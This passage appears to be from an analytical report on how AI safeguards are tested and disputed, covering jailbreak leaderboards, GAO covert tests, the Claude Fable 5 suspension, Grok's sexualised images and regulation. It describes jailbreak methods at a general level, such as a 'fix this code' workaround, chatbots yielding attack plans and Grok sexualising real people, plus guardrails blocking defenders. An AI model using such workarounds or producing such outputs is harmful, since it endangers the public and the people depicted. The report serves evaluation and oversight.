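The second figure in the table allows a rough estimate of the total number of abusive networks. Suppose a company finds 200 in a year. Police, victims and other developers separately find 50 that used the same company's model, and the company had already found 20 of these. It caught 20 / 50 = 40% of the networks that outsiders found. If that rate holds for all networks, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500, and the company missed 300. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and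 counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

With only 50 outside cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. It is more likely to be below 40% than above, because careless abusers tend to appear on both lists, while careful ones tend to be missing from both. The outside list must not include cases the company itself passed on. Firms that investigate break-ins could supply some of the cases, since they start from the victim's computers and may find misuse that the model's developer never noticed. Google's threat reports already cover misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as of Gemini. Developers also exchange tips about abusers, so each could publish, without naming anyone, how many of the tips it received were about accounts it had already banned.

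## Attack tests by outside researchers and governments

Unlike a developer watching its own customers, an outside tester who attacks a product knows about every attempt, including the successful ones, and can calculate a success rate without the company's records. Two such tests in 2026 seem to contradict each other. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, found no reliable way to break the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors working for the US Congress got workable attack plans from each of the four most-used chatbots, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

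### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. They looked for universal jailbreaks on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The test had four steps:

1. An AI model drafted 360 harmful requests, 72 on each subject. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half make the harmful purpose plain.
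2. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.
3. They tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they ran it on all 72.
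4. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests on a subject, or 54 of 72.

The early rounds save a lot of money and reject few effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the first round only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
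|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks. Grok 4.5 did not have the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert's attacks found in Grok 4.3, but it did no better on the other subjects.

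The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of getting help with cyberattacks from Grok 4.5 at $24. The paper also estimates that finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it works would cost an attacker $206 if they screen attacks cheaply first and $954 if they don't. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest by every method, but all the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

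The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject. The paper does not support this, because it counts jailbreaks that work in at least one subject and reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Even the biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because FAR.AI used an AI model to mark the answers and it missed many successful attacks. When FAR.AI checked the model against 600 answers labelled by people, it had wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes and missed 24% of the real successes. If it missed successes evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology it missed a third, so on the same assumption even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses can't have been quite that even, since ten biology attacks on Grok 4.3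 did count as universal. Still, the marking may have hidden biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini.

This problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. People read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule for the industry, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help with the five subjects, though other attacks may still work. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can already stop with published methods, such as classifiers and probes, which several companies use in their products, so a model that fails is behind what competitors have shown to be possible.

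This standard is a sensible way to set a minimum, because nobody has to agree on how much safety is enough. Governments could require it of any model they buy. It could also help a court decide what "industry-standard guardrails" are. It wouldn't help in the case against xAI over Grok's sexual images, because it covers only weapons and hacking.

If the list of attacks is fixed, a developer could train its model to recognise the 67 building blocks and leave it vulnerable to others. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to update the list. A regulator that adopted the standard would need to do the same, and would also have to define "reliably". FAR.AI sets the threshold at 75%, but a model that helps with 70% of requests about nerve agents would still be unsafe.

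### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to learn what someone with an ordinary account could obtain. They used two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and a physical attack on the electricity grid. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. The GAO described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report requested by Senator Maggie Hassan.

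All four platforms produced a plan with a method and a specific target, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the testers always got past them with common techniques.

Nobody could try out the plans, so the GAO judged whether they were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could check safely. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). "Viable" means that the GAO judged the information sufficient, which is a weaker finding than showing that an untrained person could carry out the plan.

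The GAO notes that its testers obtained no new information, but that the platforms assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that uplift properly requires a second group of people who have only a search engine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made such a comparison for a laboratory task with viruses, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for the experiment compared with the internet-only group. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with AI would have. A similar comparison for the GAO's scenarios would show how much a working safeguard could prevent.

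The four companies told the GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. This is plausible, but only repeating the test could confirm it. By the time the GAO released its report on 18 November, all four companies had newer models on the market. The GAO did not publicly identify which platform produced which plan, so customers can't compare the companies, but it shared its findings with any of the four that asked.

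One test per platform can show that someone can get past a safeguard, but it gives little information about how often they would succeed. Even if each test had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 20. The results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because the tasks differed. One platform produced a bomb plan, for example, and another produced a plan for attacking substations.

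### How long experts need

AISI has attacked models from most of the leading developers, often with their cooperation, and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. These times are for requests about biological misuse, where developers have invested most.

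The time AISI's experts needed to get past a model's safeguards depended on both the subject and the model. On a single model, they needed about five hours for biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company that advertises how long its model withstood attack should therefore say which subject the attackers asked about.

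A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the result as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which is too broad because the comparison covered only two models. The 10-minute figure is low because the experts used a public attack they already knew, while the seven hours include the work of finding a new one. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocked it.

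AISI also looked at whether more capable models are harder to break. In a competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the differences between models in resistance to attack. Davies credits the improvement in resistance mainly to deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training. A regulator therefore should not assume that a developer's next model will be safer because it is more capable.

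By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models, so outsiders may get fewer such results.

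### Scores that keep up with new models

The models in these tests are no longer the newest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results soon after each model's release. It combines attacks collected in public competitions with questions kept private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows how often a single attempt got harmful help from each of three models released in November 2026.

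| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can try more than once, so a 2.9% success rate offers less protection than it seems to. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Success here means getting one harmful answer, which is far easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests.

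Average success rates also hide differences between attackers. In Gray Swan's competition in late November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. A skilled attacker's chance of success per attempt is therefore higher than 2.8%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

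Neither FAR.AI's leaderboard nor these success rates show how many harmless requests a model refuses, so a developer could do well on both by blocking all chemistry questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that credits models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subject, with more weight on the refusals. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, in which common attack techniques disguise the harmful requests.

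A combined score can still mislead a buyer. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 70) / 3 ≈ 89. A model that refused 92% and answered 95% would score (2 × 92 + 95) / 3 = 93, ranking higher even though it helped with eight times as many harmful requests. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second model, but a regulator worried about weapons should look at the two rates separately.

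Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without any filters, as an attacker would. Its index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including help with weapons of mass destruction and hacking. It leaves sexual images made without consent for a later version, so it would not have detected that problem in Grok's image generator. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, helped draw up the index's list of risks.

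### Why FAR.AI and the GAO seem to disagree

FAR.AI and the GAO both got past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini, so their results conflict only on Claude and ChatGPT. The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | FAR.AI | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late June and mid-July 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Harms | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks | Homemade bombs, physical attacks on the grid |
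| Attackers | Software that sent fixed attacks | People who carried on after a refusal |
| Success | One attack works on at least 54 of 72 requests | One plan that the GAO judges viable |
| Size | 1,500 attacks on each model | One test of each platform |

The GAO finished its tests before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, which has much broader filters. Newer safeguards may account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

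The type of harm matters more for the grid attack than for the bombs. Developers put their strongest filters on biology, chemistry and hacking, and a plan to damage a substation with firearms falls outside all three. FAR.AI did not test anything similar to that plan, but it did test explosives, and Claude and GPT also resisted its attacks there.

Many parts of an attack plan are also harmless on their own. Anyone might ask when a convention takes place or where a city's substations are, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails applies too. FAR.AI chose technical requests that are hard to pass off as innocent, which makes its grading clearer but leaves out requests like these.

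FAR.AI's attacks could not adapt to the model's answers. Some included a follow-up message, but it was scripted in advance. The GAO's testers, by contrast, had hours to react to each refusal. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, including the automated one from AISI, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. It acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models.

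The standard for success probably explains the most about why FAR.AI's and the GAO's results differ. If an attack worked on 40% of requests, FAR.AI would record no universal jailbreak, because 40% is below its 75% threshold. A tester who needs one good answer and has three independent tries would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Both results would be correct, so a company could truthfully quote FAR.AI's and a senator the GAO's.

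A regulator could test how much each difference matters by changing one at a time. For example, it could run FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the spring versions, if the companies still offer them, and have human testers repeat the GAO's two scenarios on the current versions. If the human testers still succeeded, newer safeguards could not be the main explanation.

### What a clean test can prove

Safeguard tests often end without a single success, and statisticians have a simple rule for what that shows. Suppose each attack drawn at random from some collection has a chance p of working. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is:

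p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester tries n attacks and none succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of such attacks work. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 failed attacks, the limit is 0.3%. To support a claim of one in a million, the tester would need about three million attacks without a success.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 comes from the same rule, which in effect divides the cost of the whole search by three. A search twice as large that also found nothing would have produced a figure about twice as high, so the figure depends on FAR.AI's budget as well as on the models. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same figure in biology.

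The rule is correct, but it applies to randomly chosen attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of these were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000, yet a random test of 1,000 combinations would still miss them all about one time in 20.

Attackers don't choose their attacks at random either. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the expert chose. If a company had tested that model with only 100 random attacks, it would have had a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks, and could then have announced a rate below 3%. That rate would have been correct for random attacks but far too low for the expert's.

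That expert did not even tailor the attacks to Gemini. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but someone who learns from each refusal raises their chance of success as they go. Once a jailbreak works, p stays close to 100% until the developer fixes the flaw.

Tests by skilled people who are free to adapt give better evidence, and the rule of three also works for the hours they spend. If they find nothing in T hours, the average time to a first success is probably at least T/3. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on its newest classifier system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, which suggests an average of at least about 580 hours. This estimate assumes a constant chance of success, so it may overstate the time needed by attackers who are still learning. An auditor given such a figure should ask how skilled the testers were, whether they could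 see why an attempt had failed, and whether they used automated attacks. If they didn't use automated attacks, AISI's method from February 2026 would be a good place to start.

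## Cases in which a safeguard's claimed effect was disputed

Anthropic reported that, before Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, people in a bug bounty had attacked its filters for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that suggests finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. An outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and no single harmful request about hacking succeeded. Three days after the launch, Anthropic took the model offline worldwide to comply with a US government order. The order followed a report of a way round the filters.

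Anthropic and the government disagreed mostly about how much that report mattered. Other disputes have concerned whether a safeguard worked as the company announced, as with Grok's image restrictions, or an advertised error rate.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, to vetted partners |
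| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warns officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic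 says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

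### What each side says

Most of what the public knows about the order comes from people with a stake in it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

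The two sides also describe the jailbreak differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities. That would have been a very serious failure, but the article cites no test results, and Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, describes a much smaller one. Nolan cites another report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

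In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order in Congress. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which belongs to the same department. He also said no review by other departments had been required.

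CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is therefore important, but it reached the public through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested the filters from before and after the suspension and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the researchers tried or how many succeeded. If the description is fair, CAISI thought highly of the same filters that its department had found inadequate. Both judgements could be right, because a filter can be the strongest on the market and still be too weak for the model it protects. CAISI could clear this up by publishing how often its attacks succeeded against the old and new filters.

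### Whether the finding justified the order

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could also write the same exploit. An attacker who already had those models would have gained nothing from what Amazon obtained from Fable 5.

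About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories use such tools every day, so they are well placed to judge what other models can do. They are less able to judge the jailbreak, since, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

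The comparison shows what Amazon obtained with the technique, but not what someone could have obtained by using it on harder code. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Amazon's test used flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Weaker models could find these flaws, so the test could not show whether the technique also gave access to the skills that distinguish Mythos 5 from those models.

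A harder test could have shown whether Amazon's technique exposed abilities unique to Mythos. Suppose researchers collect 100 difficult, unpublished flaws, of which Opus 4.8 finds 20 and Mythos 5 finds 60. If Fable 5 finds 22 with Amazon's technique, the filters still block nearly all of Mythos 5's extra ability, and the jailbreak is minor. If it finds 58, the filters have failed at their main task, even though the request looks just as innocent. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has published only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

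Officials seem to have been thinking about what the model underneath the filters could do. According to Nolan, one told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This concern had some basis, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AISI uses to test hacking skills.

AISI also provided the strongest public evidence against the filters. According to an account quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), AISI's testers spent two more days extending a jailbreak, which then sometimes allowed an agent using tools to take several malicious steps in a row. This is closer to an actual attack than repairing code is. Anthropic had already disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether AISI's result had influenced the order.

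The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a reasonable general case for intervention, arguing that if people can easily get round Fable's safeguards, the risk could be large enough that a government would step in if this were any other technology. Amazon's technique was easy, but the output it was shown to unlock was ordinary, while AISI's more worrying result took experts extra days and worked only some of the time.

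On the public evidence, Amazon's report justified an urgent demand for tests on harder code, and perhaps a temporary limit on cybersecurity requests, but not cutting off every foreign user, including those who only wanted help with tasks such as spreadsheets. The order is even harder to explain for Mythos 5, because its users were vetted partners who already had the model without cybersecurity filters, so a way round Fable's filters gave them nothing new. The government may have had secret evidence that would change this assessment, but neither Sacks nor Kessler described any.

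### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic trained the new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, so the block rate of over 99% that Anthropic reports covers only that technique. A classifier can score this well and still miss other wordings, which attackers will try. To show that the fix works more generally, Anthropic would need to report the block rate for new variations written by people who had not seen the classifier's training examples.

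Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find, repair and test flaws. The new classifier's extra false positives partly support her prediction. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain in the software.

The end of the restrictions doesn't show that the classifier satisfied the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already cited "significant progress" in a 26 June letter restoring some access to Mythos 5, which doesn't have Fable's cybersecurity filters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that before the rest of the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models,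 and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

Lutnick said his department had re-evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Because the new classifier, the promises and two weeks of talks coincided, an auditor can't tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough.

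Other developers have also been affected. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that both companies asked for a repeatable process for future releases. Such a process needs an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic drafted its severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and depend on four criteria:

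| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
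| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Each severity level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones (5³), so a company that published only the average severity of its jailbreaks could hide a critical one.

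A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation, unlike a zero on the other three criteria. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 therefore rates CJS-0 today, however easy it is to find and use. A rating is hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

A rating can also rise over time. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score once someone publishes it. Amazon's technique was in the news within days. A jailbreak may therefore be most dangerous just after publication, when it is widely known and other models have not yet caught up.

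If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0, the lowest level on the draft scale, because weaker models matched everything in the report. The jailbreak preceded a worldwide suspension, and the company that suffered the suspension drafted the scale. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but an official worried about harder code would reach a different rating by testing the technique on it. The draft allows the final rating to be higher than the calculated one, for example if the jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in common software, but never lower. An outsider should have a say in whether to raise a rating, because a developer has little reason to raise the rating of its own failure.

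In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry version. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as a CVSS-style rating of jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. CVSS is the 0-to-10 system that companies' security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to fix first, so the format will be familiar to the people who act on the ratings.

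CVSS keeps the fixed properties of a flaw separate from conditions that change, such as whether criminals are already exploiting it. A jailbreak rating could likewise keep a fixed record of what the model did and a separate danger score that is updated as other tools improve.

### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, Grok's sexualised pictures of real people were on public display, so nobody needed a harder test to see what it could do. The dispute was over whether xAI had stopped Grok from producing them.

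On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Payment details make abusers easier to identify, but a paywall doesn't restrict which images subscribers can make. X added a technical block on 14 January, but Engadget found that it did not cover the separate Grok app.

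Reuters published a larger retest on 3 February. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% may be an improvement, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which suggests that blocking them was feasible.

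Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualised pictures as before. X's announcement may therefore have been roughly accurate about the account while the chatbot went on making similar images in private. Outsiders who counted only public posts would have missed the private images and concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The reporters avoided a legal and ethical problem by using their own faces. A regulator could do the same with staff volunteers, testing every version of the product each month with a fixed set of requests. This method would not work for images of children, which testers may not lawfully try to make.

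Official action began quickly in several countries:

| Authority | First steps in 2026 | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok around 10 January | Whether its safeguards prevented sexual deepfakes |
| Ofcom (UK) | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Whether X assessed the risks and protected users from illegal content |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded on 16 January that xAI stop | Whether xAI broke state law on sexual images |
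| European Commission | Opened proceedings on 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features |
| UK and Irish data protection authorities | Opened inquiries on 3 and 17 February | Whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully |

The blocks in Asia produced the fastest results. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised further safeguards. But promises are weak evidence that the safeguards work, and Reuters was still getting sexualised images in the last week of January.

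The other authorities are asking broader questions and need internal records to answer them. None of the European or Californian inquiries had reached a decision by the end of February. X could lose the European Commission's case even if its filter now works, because the Commission is asking what X did before it launched the features. Ofcom's inquiry could end well for X even if the standalone Grok service kept failing, because Ofcom said in February that British law on chatbots did not let it investigate images made there.

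### Accuracy claims tested by law

When a company advertises a number, consumer protection law offers a simpler way to dispute it. The regulator only has to decide whether the company had good grounds for what it told customers, not how safe the product should be.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. A hallucination is a made-up statement in an AI model's output. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 Pieces settled without paying a fine and denied wrongdoing.

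A severe-error rate of 0.001% is extremely hard to confirm. By the rule of three, staff would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of work for one person. Software can do the checking instead, but then the result depends on how many errors it misses. The rate also depends on what the company counts as severe. If 100,000 summaries contain 500 invented statements and the company classifies only one as severe, it can report a rate of 0.001%, though a doctor might find many of the other 499 alarming.

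The settlement requires Pieces, if it advertises an error rate, to explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or to use an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. The settlement did not establish the true error rate, so a hospital that read it would know only that the advertised rate was doubtful.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed Workado's claim that its detector for AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, where random guessing would average 50%. The FTC also said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

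Under the FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, Workado may not make claims about its detector's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence, notify customers and send compliance reports to the FTC.

### What ended the disputes

The evidence that changed a company's behaviour was often weaker than the evidence needed to show whether its safeguard worked.

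| Case | Best evidence about the claim | What changed the company's position | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and AISI's attacks | A government order, then negotiation | How much of Mythos's extra ability the technique could unlock |
| Grok | Repeated trials by journalists | Public pressure, blocks and investigations | How often private users still got such images |
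| Pieces | The state's investigation of the advertised rate | A settlement | The true error rate |
| Workado | An independent accuracy test | An FTC order | Accuracy on each kind of text that customers check |

Workado's claim was the easiest to test because it was a number that an outsider could check using documents of known origin. The journalists could also test Grok easily, because they could see from each picture whether a request had succeeded. For Fable 5, the missing experiment required difficult, unpublished flaws and access to Mythos 5, which few outsiders had. A regulator that wants disputes settled by measurement should ask companies to state in advance which test would prove their claim wrong, and to give someone independent the access needed to run it.

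These four cases can't show how common false claims are, because each drew attention for involving a famous product, a shocking harm or an implausibly good number. Suppose 1,000 companies each make one claim about their safeguards, and 100 of the claims are false. If regulators pursue none, it will look as if every claim is true. If they pursue only the ten most suspicious and prove nine false, it will look as if 90% of claims are false, when the true share is 10%.

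Testing a random sample would avoid this problem. If a regulator tested 100 randomly chosen advertised claims and 12 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 7% and 20%. The sample would need to include small companies and dull products, which rarely attract journalists or jailbreakers.

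## Inspection by auditors and regulators with legal or inside access

Access to the unfiltered model might have settled the dispute over Claude Fable 5, but few outsiders had it. Some officials can now demand that kind of access, and some developers have let auditors into their offices. The easiest way to compare what officials and auditors can find out is to follow a single claim, such as a company's statement that its safeguards block help with biological weapons.

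### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce any "systemic risk" they pose. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, four months ago.

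A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out the duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, one of them from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, normally by the time of release. The report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

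If the AI Office can't tell from the company's documents whether the claim is true, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act lets it request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover a copy of the model without safeguards, although the Act doesn't mention one. The Commission can then require the company to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other Western regulator has such strong powers to check the claim and act on what it finds. But officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn only the outcome.

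### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any.

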